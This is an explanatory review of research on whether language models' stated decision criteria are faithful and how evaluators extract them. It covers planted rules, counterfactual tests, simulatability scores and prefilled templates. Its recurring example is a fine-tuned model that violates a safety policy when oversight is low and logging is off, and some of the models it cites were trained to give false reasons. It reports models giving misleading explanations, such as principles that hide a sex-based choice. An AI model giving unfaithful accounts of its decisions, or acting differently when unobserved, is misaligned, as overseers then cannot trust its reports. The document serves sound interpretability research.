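# How reliable are the decision criteria that language models report, and how can they be extracted?

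## What a decision criterion is and how a report of one is checked

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People now use these models to write and also to decide things such as which of two job candidates is better qualified, whether a patient's readings point to heart disease, or whether a request breaks a policy. A decision criterion is a feature of the case that changes what the model decides, together with any threshold or weight attached to it. When a model answers yes or no, for example, price is a criterion only if changing it would change the answer in some cases, however often the model mentions price.

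A model asked for its decision criteria will usually give some, but they may not match what drove the choice. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate, and a higher logit makes a candidate more likely to appear. In a chat, the model writes its reply in a part of the transcript called the assistant turn. A yes-or-no decision therefore depends on whether "yes" or "no" has the higher logit at one point in the assistant turn. The model picks the tokens of its explanation in the same way, before or after the decision, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that the explanation describes the computation that produced the decision.

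### Fields, thresholds and weights

Most of what follows uses one example from *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models on decision rules written by the researchers. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. It sees ten fields, each a named property of the case. Its rule is to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70 out of 100. For simplicity, every other case gets a no. In the example case, oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is 90, and the model answers yes. The other seven fields include the user's status, which is unauthorised, a user trust score of 22 and a request complexity of 85.

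The loosest statement of this criterion is a list of fields: oversight, logging and risk. A rule with thresholds also specifies which values favour a yes and where the cutoff between yes and no is.

The third common form is an attribute weight, a number for how strongly, and in which direction, an attribute moves the choice. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues use weights in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) for choices between two options, such as two condos that differ in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. Each attribute has a weight between −100 and +100. The decision-maker multiplies each attribute's value by its weight, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the higher total.

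Weights let one field compensate for another, which a strict rule does not. Suppose the safety-policy model gave 20 points for low oversight, 20 for logging being off and one for each point of risk, and answered yes above 110. With low oversight and no logging, it would behave exactly like the original rule, since 40 plus the risk score exceeds 110 exactly when risk exceeds 70. But if oversight is low, logging is on and risk is 95, the total is 115, so the weighted model answers yes where the rule answers no. Both models use the same fields, so a list of those fields would not be enough to tell them apart.

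Thresholds are much harder to recover than field names. Zhong and colleagues write their rules as decision trees, which test one field after another until they reach an answer. The rule depth is the number of fields tested before the answer. A tree of depth *d* uses *d* fields but contains 2^*d* − 1 tests, each of which can have its own threshold, so a tree of depth three has three fields and up to seven thresholds.

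A tree also shows the difference between a reason for one decision and a rule that covers many. "Oversight was low, logging was off and risk was above 70" describes one path through the tree. A full tree of depth three has eight such paths, and Zhong and colleagues sample their trees so that each answer covers between 40% and 60% of cases. Several other paths must therefore also end in yes, so an accurate reason for this one decision leaves out most of the rule.

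### Three ways for a report to fail

Two scores help grade a report. Field F1 measures only whether the report names the right fields. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of named fields that belong to the rule, and recall, the share of the rule's fields that the report names. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Held-out accuracy is how often the report, applied as a rule to new cases, gives the model's actual answer.

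The table shows grades for four reports on the example. The accuracy column is based on the assumptions that each two-valued field takes either value equally often, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and all the fields vary independently.

| Report, read as a rule for "yes" | Field F1 | Held-out accuracy | A case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight low, logging off, risk above 70 | 1 | 100% | none |
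| User unauthorised, complexity above 80, trust below 50 | 0 | 88% | the original case with logging on |
| Oversight low, logging off, risk above 50 | 1 | 95% | the original case with risk at 60 |
| Oversight low | 0.5 | 57.5% | the original case with logging on |

The fields in the report about authorisation, complexity and trust are all wrong, although every statement in it is true of the case and sounds relevant. Zhong and colleagues trained some of their models to give exactly this explanation. The rule so rarely yields a yes that a reader who always guessed "no" would score 92.5%, more than this report's 88%. Zhong and colleagues keep the two answers near balance, which removes most of the advantage of always guessing the same answer.

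A report that puts the risk threshold at 50 names the right fields but the wrong threshold, and field F1 cannot detect this error. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of error in models that nobody had trained to mislead. The researchers asked seven models to edit a case so that the model's own prediction would flip. In the simplest task, the model predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had collected each model's answers for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew where its prediction changed. When any edit was allowed, the models' edits flipped the prediction 97% of the time on average, mostly by changing far more than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would flip it, the rate fell to 36%. The task had only two fields, so the models are very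 unlikely to have failed because they didn't know which ones mattered.

"Yes, because oversight is low" fails differently. It fits the current case but predicts the wrong answer in the next one, where oversight is still low but logging is on. In a real example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 agreed that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Newer models do this too. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it carries straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to carry on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

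### Faithful and plausible

All three bad reports could satisfy a reader, so the literature distinguishes between faithful and plausible reports. A report is faithful if it matches what drove the decision, and plausible if it sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about reports that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one shown to a judge who is weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

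*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) formally defines a faithfulness metric as a function of the input, the answer, the explanation and the model, whereas a reader who rates plausibility has only the first three.

Chen and colleagues measured how often people could work out a model's answers to related questions from its explanation, and compared that with ratings of the explanation's factual correctness and logic. They found no correlation. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more accurate about its behavior.

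Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a report is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

### Four ways to check a report

The clearest way to check a report is to compare it with a planted rule, one that experimenters have put into the model by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on 100,000 cases with the rule's answers, and kept only models that gave the right answer on more than 95% of validation cases. Grading a report is simple because the researchers know the rule's fields and thresholds.

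This assumes that the model learned the rule in its training examples, and learning is never perfect. Plunkett and colleagues trained two models on choices made with random weights, then used fresh choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. The learned weights correlated with the training weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers graded the models' reports against the learned weights. Even a model that matches the planted rule 95% of the time may have learned a different rule. In the safety-policy example, the risk threshold matters only when oversight is low and logging is off, which is a quarter of all cases, so a model that had learned a threshold of 50 would still agree with the planted rule 95% of the time. If that model reported "above 50", the report would be faithful, but the check would mark it wrong. Matching answers also don't prove that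 a model reaches them by the same method as the rule, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models contain anything structured like a tree.

Most models in use have no planted rule. For these, researchers can fit a behavioural model, a simple statistical model of many past choices, and compare its weights with the ones the language model reports. This assumes that the statistical model has the same form as the real decision. If it adds up weighted fields while the language model follows a strict rule, the fitted weights will only approximate that rule, and an accurate report may look wrong when compared with them. The choices also have to vary enough to separate the effects of different fields. If logging is off in every low-oversight case, researchers can't tell which of the two mattered, however many such cases they collect.

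A more direct test is to change one field of the input and see whether the decision changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If the explanations had been faithful, the model would still have favored the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

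Matton and colleagues score faithfulness as the correlation between two numbers across the concepts in a question, where a concept is roughly a field. The first number is how far the model's distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second is how often the model's explanations include the concept as an influence.

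The method assumes that each field can change while the others stay fixed, which is not always possible in real descriptions. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied the procedure to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patient records. The method can also miss the effects of fields that work together. Under the safety-policy rule, for example, the answer is no when oversight is high and logging is on. It stays no if only oversight drops or only logging is turned off, so changing one field at a time shows no effect from either in that case, even though high oversight or active logging alone is enough to block a yes.

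The remaining check asks whether the report is any use to someone trying to predict the model. Mayne and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, show an observer (another language model) a case, the first model's answer, and a related case. The observer predicts the answer to the related case, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

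(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An observer who goes from 70% to 79% has gained 9 points out of a possible 30, for a score of 0.3. A negative score means that the explanation misled. The related cases come from real datasets and differ from the original in at most two fields, which lets some joint effects show up and keeps the cases realistic.

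The result of this check depends heavily on which related cases the researchers choose. If the cases differ too much from the original, the observer needs to know about the model's general knowledge as well as its criteria. Mayne and colleagues mention a model that judged a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting its answer about a pea and a dollar bill requires knowing the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. The check also rewards reports that help the observer predict, whether or not they are faithful. If unauthorised requests nearly always arrive when oversight is low, "because the user is unauthorised" would help an observer predict the model's decisions, even if changing the authorisation field alone would not change them.

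Two sound checks can give opposite results on the same report, and there is no independent record of the model's reasoning that could resolve the disagreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines whether training a model to do well on one faithfulness metric improves its results on others, and concludes that current metrics capture different notions of faithfulness. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless we know which check produced it.

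### The same question about people

Psychologists found this problem in people long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall where 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for the cause of a choice pick a plausible one instead of introspecting, and are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

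To test this, they compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. In one experiment, participants read a job applicant's file and reported how five factors, such as her academic record or a spilt cup of coffee, had affected their opinion of her. For judgements of her intelligence, the reports correlated at 0.94 with the factors' true effects. Observers who had never seen the file did just as well, at 0.98. For how much participants liked her, the reports' correlation with the true effects was −0.31. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an informed observer's guess.

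Later work has found introspection to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or between films that varied on nine attributes, then report the weight they had given each attribute. Reported weights and weights inferred from the choices correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. A panel of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the person did. The correlations were higher than in older studies partly because the behavioural models were better. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody adds up weighted attributes, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants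 did; the rest used shortcuts.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of sensible attributes, which did not include position on a table, and asked them to weight each one.

The observer test also applies to language models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an accurate self-report does not by itself show that a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. The model may have worked out the answer from the input, as an outsider could.

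Researchers disagree about how to find a language model's decision criteria. Some ask the model, either with a plain question or by placing the first words of the answer in its assistant turn and letting it continue. Others rely only on its choices and infer the criteria by fitting a behavioural model to them. A third group favours reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. A fourth uses gradient-based attribution, which scores each part of the input by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it.

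## The case for asking the model

The usual way to find out why somebody did something is to ask them. Plunkett and colleagues propose doing the same with language models, as a third approach alongside studying a model's behaviour and analysing its internal workings. Proponents claim that the answers carry information about the model's real criteria and that experimenters can measure how much, though none of them thinks the answers are always true.

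Asking the model would be useful if its answers were reliable. A plain-language answer can state any kind of rule, such as "low oversight, but only when logging is off", while a behavioural model finds only the kind its designers allowed for. Mayne and colleagues (2026) add that users can ask follow-up questions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes situations where there is little other evidence, because the behaviour is too rare to observe or the model's output is too long for a person to check.

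### Stating a rule learned from examples

Early models were bad at reporting their decision criteria. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced a set of tasks called ArticulateRules. A model sees strings of five words, each labelled true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". It labels a new string and then states the rule in its own words. On the three kinds of rule that each model applied best, the 13-billion-parameter model Curie stated the rule correctly 1% of the time, GPT-3 7% and GPT-4 72%.

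GPT-3 failed to state rules that it had learned to apply. Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned it until it labelled more than 90% of strings correctly for ten kinds of rule, even on strings altered to cause mistakes. They then asked it for the rule 200 times, and it never gave the right one. After more fine-tuning on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds and above 15% on only one.

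From GPT-4 onwards the results are better, though uneven. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) had GPT-4 state the rule it had inferred and sort new objects, then checked whether the stated rule would sort them the same way. For rules built from "and", "or" and "not", the two matched 96.3% of the time, according to the news site The Debrief. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on rules hidden in text games. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.85 for people. The paper warns that models may sometimes succeed by recalling examples they have seen, without working out any rule.

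All these tests show the model the evidence. Anyone who reads the labelled strings can work out the "lizard" rule, so a correct answer may show only that the model is good at puzzles. Sherburn and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation.

### A hundred characters with random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues designed their first experiment to keep the evidence out of sight. They made up 100 agents who each make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. For each agent, the two options always differ on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute.

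The weights determine every choice. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −60 for floor area and +90 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these. Condo A is larger by half the range of possible floor areas, and its ceiling is higher by a fifth of the range of possible ceiling heights. Its advantage over condo B is −60 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.2 = −12, so Macbeth chooses condo B.

The researchers generated 50 such choices for each agent and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all 5,000. Each training example showed two options and which one the agent preferred, but not the agent's weights.

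To estimate the weights that the models had learned, they gave each one 50 new choices per agent, each in a separate context, meaning a fresh conversation with no record of the others. They then fitted a logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best account for a series of either-or choices:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*₅*d*₅

Here P(A) is the probability of choosing option A, and each *d* is the difference between the two options on one attribute, as a fraction of that attribute's range. The fitted values *b*₁ to *b*₅ are the learned weights.

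The researchers then showed the model ten more pairs of options per agent, again in separate contexts. For each pair, they asked it to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100, without revealing which option it would choose. This was meant to make the model weigh the options without writing down a choice from which it could infer its own weights. The researchers averaged the ten answers and compared them with the learned weights. They also put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the agents' choices.

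| Model | Correlation of its reports with the learned weights | Same, for the original model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The random weights matter because a model that chose like most buyers, who like space and high ceilings, could report its weights accurately from common sense alone, without knowing anything about itself. With random weights, Macbeth is as likely to want a cramped condo as a roomy one, and nothing the model has read about condos or Macbeth would help it guess which. If the fine-tuning had only partly worked, some common-sense preferences would have survived in the learned weights, and a common-sense report would partly match them. However, the original models' reports show that this could contribute almost nothing.

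So the accuracy must come from something that the fine-tuning put into the model, but it is not yet clear what. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims about introspection in language models, say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input. They also note, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the model may be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences rather than observing a decision as it happens. A stored fact can still be accurate, but it could go out of date if later training changed the model's choices without changing the description.

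### What a correlation of 0.54 is worth

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. With a correlation of 0.54, GPT-4o's reports account for only 29% of the variation in its weights.

GPT-4o's reports don't predict the weights very precisely. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, someone who guessed zero every time would typically be off by about 58 points, the standard deviation. Someone who made the best possible use of the reports would still typically be off by about 49. The reports are better at indicating whether a weight is positive or negative. If both the weights and the reports followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that a report had the right sign about two times in three, compared with one in two for a coin flip.

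The experiment also makes reporting easier than it would be in ordinary use. The question lists all five attributes, so the model doesn't have to work out which fields matter, and the true rule is a weighted sum. But some of the shortfall may be measurement error, since 50 choices give only rough estimates of five weights. People reach about 0.80 on similar tasks, and later experiments in the same paper brought the models closer to that by training them to report.

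Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on Qwen3, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose according to the planted weights, which correlated at about 0.9 with the weights inferred from their choices. Only the largest model showed signs of being able to report what it had learned. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain.

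They then trained the 32-billion-parameter model with better settings and tested it during training. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen slightly, to 0.92, and the second had jumped to 0.83, which would account for 69% of the variation, even though the model had never seen an example of a report. However, the researchers picked these settings from a random search that scored candidates partly on how accurate the reports were, so the result is good evidence that a correlation of 0.83 is possible but weaker evidence that it is typical.

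How accurately a model reports a preference also seems to depend on where the preference is stored. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the successive stages of its computation, it could not report accurately. It did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for later layers to put it into words. If so, a poor report doesn't show that a model lacks a definite criterion, because two models can choose equally well and still differ greatly in how accurately they report their criteria.

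Evidence also suggests that the ability does not extend far beyond choices like these. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a forum post, describes models that learned a new grid-world game by trial and error. They solved the game while reasoning incoherently about its rules, and could not explain their moves when asked. The condo experiments give the model a name for every relevant factor, but a model that learns an unfamiliar game has to find its own words for what it has learned.

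### Whether an explanation helps to predict the model

For models without planted weights, Mayne and colleagues use the prediction score from the previous section, which they call normalized simulatability gain (NSG). It is the share of an observer's possible improvement that an explanation delivers. Observers predicted 72.5% of GPT-5.2's answers correctly without its explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations therefore raised accuracy by 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, for an NSG of 34.7%.

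Part of the motivation was that an older kind of test had stopped working. In those tests, researchers add a biasing hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion, and check whether the model admits to following it. In a summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say that the newest models rarely follow such hints, which leaves nothing to measure, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test based on prediction can be used even when the model makes no mistakes.

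The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and explained its answers. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset. Five other language models acted as observers. They always saw the model's answer to the first case in each pair, so an explanation could not score just by revealing that answer.

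In one question, a woman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree has a low-paid, entry-level sales job and has been with the company for at most two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation cited her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's cited the low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the paired case, she has a postgraduate degree and has been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both of these answers correctly when they had each model's own explanation. They could not have predicted the difference from the original answers alone, because those were identical.

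Explanations from each of the 18 models helped on average. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. A perfect score was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. For the largest Qwen 3 model, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have scored 78%, while its explanations achieved 36%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

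NSG varied widely by subject. Across all the models, it was 43% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored −30% on the dilemmas, so an observer would have done better to ignore its explanations. Stated confidence was a more useful guide to which explanations helped. The models rated their own confidence as high, medium or low, and explanations given with high confidence raised observers' accuracy by 12 points, compared with 4.5 points for low confidence. Oddly, the models' answers were less often correct when their confidence was high.

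How much an explanation helps also depends on who reads it. The paper tested five language models as observers. According to its figures, explanations removed about a third of the errors of the three weaker observers but only about a quarter of those of the two stronger ones, which could predict more without help. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test in a single domain and included human readers. Mayne and colleagues cite those results as positive too.

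None of this tests exact thresholds. The researchers sorted ages, incomes and other numbers into broad bands before the models saw them, so an observer only needed to know, for example, that age mattered and in which direction. In an earlier study with the same lead author, Mayne and colleagues did test cutoffs and found that models usually failed to make the smallest edit that would flip their own prediction. The two results are consistent if explanations often identify the right fields but rarely the cutoffs.

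### Explanations that mislead every observer

An explanation can also make observers' predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest rate in the paper's breakdown, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Observers would have predicted wrongly in some of these cases without any explanation, so the figures probably overstate the harm the explanations did.

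The moral dilemma from the previous section, in which GPT-5.2 changed course when the sexes were swapped, is one of these cases. The men were in a car heading for a concrete barrier, and the women were crossing the road on a red signal. GPT-5.2 never mentioned sex. It justified staying on course by saying that swerving would create a new hazard for people outside the car, and that pedestrians deserve strong protection even when they cross illegally. The same reasons apply when the women are in the car and the men are crossing, yet in that version GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

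Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same two answers, and also justified the first with a principle against actively causing harm. A preference for sparing the women would explain both models' choices, but neither model's stated principle does.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models hide the criteria they are not supposed to use, as cases like this suggest. For each field, they calculated a relative risk by dividing the rate of highly misleading explanations in pairs where the field changed by the rate in pairs where it did not. A value of 1 means that the field made no difference. In the income task, the relative risk was about 1.6 for education and 1.3 for occupation, but close to 1 for race, sex and age. In the breast cancer task, it was highest for radiation therapy, at 1.83. In the moral dilemmas, it was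 only about 1.1 for social status.

They conclude that most misleading explanations come from the difficulty of describing how relevant fields affect a decision, not from an attempt to hide bias. The most influential fields are not always the hardest to describe. For example, the degree of malignancy influenced the breast cancer predictions most, but its relative risk was near 1.

A relative risk of 1 for race means that explanations mislead about as often when race changes as when it doesn't, so they can still be misleading about race. In one income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the dominant factor. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education did not. Its explanation for the first prediction mentioned neither race nor marital status. Since both changed at once,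 we can't tell which of them mattered, but the explanation left out at least one field that did.

### Whether a useful explanation is a true one

An unfaithful explanation could still help an observer predict a model's answers by changing what the observer expects. Without explanations, the observers in Mayne and colleagues' study tended to expect too much change. When the model kept its answer, they predicted a switch between 17% and 39% of the time. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues see this correction of a bias as a further benefit of explanations. A sceptic could reply that any confident justification, true or not, might make a reader expect the model to stick to its answer.

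Language models may also use explanations in unusual ways. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied a related test in which an observer model sees explanations of some of a classifier's decisions and then predicts its decisions on new texts. The observers often seemed to classify the texts themselves, paying little attention to the explanations. On several datasets they scored above 70% given only the task description and the category names. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1" to prevent this, the best-scoring explanation revealed which name belonged to which label but nothing about how the classifier worked.

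These results count less against NSG than against some other uses of prediction scores. NSG subtracts whatever the observer can predict without the explanation, so an observer that ignores explanations would lower the score. But *Self-CTRL* (2026) points out that this subtraction gives an explanation credit only for behaviour that an outsider could not already predict. A model with ordinary criteria could describe them perfectly and still score close to zero. A low NSG is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is false, and a high NSG shows that the explanation was informative but not what it was informative about.

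To answer the objection that any plausible explanation would do, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a different model that gave the same answer. The replacements helped less in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, although they still delivered most of the gain. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have information about their own criteria that an outsider could not get from their answers. They leave open how models get this information, which might come from introspection or from facts about their own behaviour picked up during training.

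They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it lets a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases, which is also how researchers judge simple statistical models that approximate complicated ones. They reject the idea that a faithful explanation has to do more than this, but accept that their definition makes NSG an average, and that it may not offer enough assurance where a single misleading explanation could do serious damage.

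## Prefilled answer templates

A model answering a plain question can pad its reply, hedge, or explain a different decision from the one it made earlier. With a prefilled template, the evaluator writes the first words of the assistant turn and the model continues from there, which removes much of this freedom.

A prefilled template works because a model predicts each token from all the text before it, regardless of who wrote it. If the model's turn already contains "yes, because", the most likely next words are a reason for saying yes, which the evaluator treats as the model's reason.

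Developers have mostly used prefilling to control format. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to recommend starting Claude's answer with an opening brace so that it would skip the introduction and output structured data. In another Anthropic example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the prefill ends "it would be green because". The developer chose green, so the continuation would reveal little about how Claude chooses colours. A template meant to recover criteria has to insert a decision that the model itself made.

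### "Yes, because"

Zhong and colleagues first record the model's answer to a case. They then prefill its turn with that answer, followed by "because", and let the model write ten more tokens. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the token with the highest logit and the same case always gives the same continuation. They repeat this for ten cases and give the cases, answers and continuations to GPT-5.1, which writes the rule that seems to explain them.

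In the safety-policy example, a model trained to give true reasons would continue the template with "oversight_level = Low, logging = Off, and risk_estimation > 70". A model trained to give false reasons would cite the user's authorisation, the request's complexity and the trust score.

Neither reason fits into ten tokens. Models often split a field name such as "oversight_level" into several tokens, and punctuation and digits take up more. By a rough count, the true reason needs almost twenty, so the continuation would stop around "logging = Off" and leave out the risk threshold. A shorter version, "oversight = Low and risk > 70", just fits. Ten tokens can hold two conditions, or perhaps three with short names.

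Ten continuations partly make up for this. Different branches of a planted tree can test the fields in different orders, so a field missing from one reason may come first in another. An evaluator could also allow more tokens, but when Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent search for better ways to recover the rules, its final method also used ten tokens.

That search also produced a variant of the template. If gradient-based attribution gives one field a score more than 1.5 times that of the runner-up, the evaluator adds the field to the prefill, and the model can then supply a value or threshold for it. Because the evaluator chose the field, its presence in the answer is no longer evidence that it matters.

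### What the format gains and costs

The main advantage of a prefilled template is that it ties the reason to a known decision. Mayne and colleagues found that models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, so a model explaining itself freely might defend a different answer from the one it first gave. The template also prevents openings such as "as an AI, I have no preferences". Because every reason starts at the same point and has the same maximum length, evaluators can easily compare reasons across cases and models.

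The drawback is that the reason comes after the decision, so it can't have contributed to it. The model has to finish a sentence that defends "yes", just as it would if a coin flip had chosen "yes".

The model also cannot deliberate before giving its reason, since the first word after "because" has to be part of that reason. This matters most for models that normally reason before they decide. Anthropic never supported prefilling together with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude writes out its reasoning first. A prefilled reason from Claude could therefore only describe how it decides without extended thinking, and it may use different criteria when it reasons first.

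### Models that never learned to give reasons

Zhong and colleagues trained a third group of models on cases and answers without reasons. After "yes, because", these models mostly wrote nothing or made something up. One of them had learned to recommend used cars and reject new ones. Given a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, it answered yes but wrote nothing after "yes, because".

In every fine-tuning example, the answer ended after "yes" or "no", so the model strongly tends to stop there. The fine-tuning also never linked the rule to words that describe it, so if the model does continue, it has to rely on what it learned earlier, including the usual reasons for buying a car. It might well mention the price, which matters to most buyers but isn't part of this rule.

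The models' size may have contributed, since they have two billion parameters and Atkinson and colleagues saw signs of accurate self-reports only in much larger ones. Every model in the group had learned to apply a rule, so a blank continuation doesn't mean that there is no rule. The template can only bring out a description the model can give. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, it helped with models trained to give true reasons and produced misleading answers from models trained to give false ones.

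### One-token forced choices

An even more restrictive format omits the reason. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose from menus of investments by replying with a single token, such as "A" or "B". Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. One menu offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%.

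They treat the logits as a measure of how much the model values each option. If *u* is an option's logit and *τ* is the temperature, then

P(A) / P(B) = exp[(*u*_A − *u*_B) / *τ*].

At a temperature of 1, a logit gap of 2 makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B, so a single run shows which option the model prefers and how strongly. For models whose logits are hidden, Buchanan and Foster estimated the same quantities from repeated choices.

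A model can't invent a reason in this format, but a single choice doesn't reveal its criterion. The researchers had to vary return and risk over many menus and infer how each model traded one against the other. All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. An intermediate format lets the model name one decisive attribute and nothing else.

Buchanan and Foster compare one-token choices to what psychologists call System 1, meaning fast, associative thinking. The comparison also fits prefilled reasons. They also found that a fixed format still influences the answers. The models ranked investments consistently, but an option's value could change when it was moved within the menu or when a plainly worse third option was added. Evaluators who use "yes, because" could similarly reorder the fields and check whether the reason changes.

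### Whether models notice the inserted words

Researchers who prefill the start of a model's answer assume that the model will continue as if it had written that text itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) tests whether models can detect that they didn't write it.

A model might reject harmful text for its content alone, so the researchers used 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as "indie games or blockbuster games?" They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those where the model chose the same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 questions.

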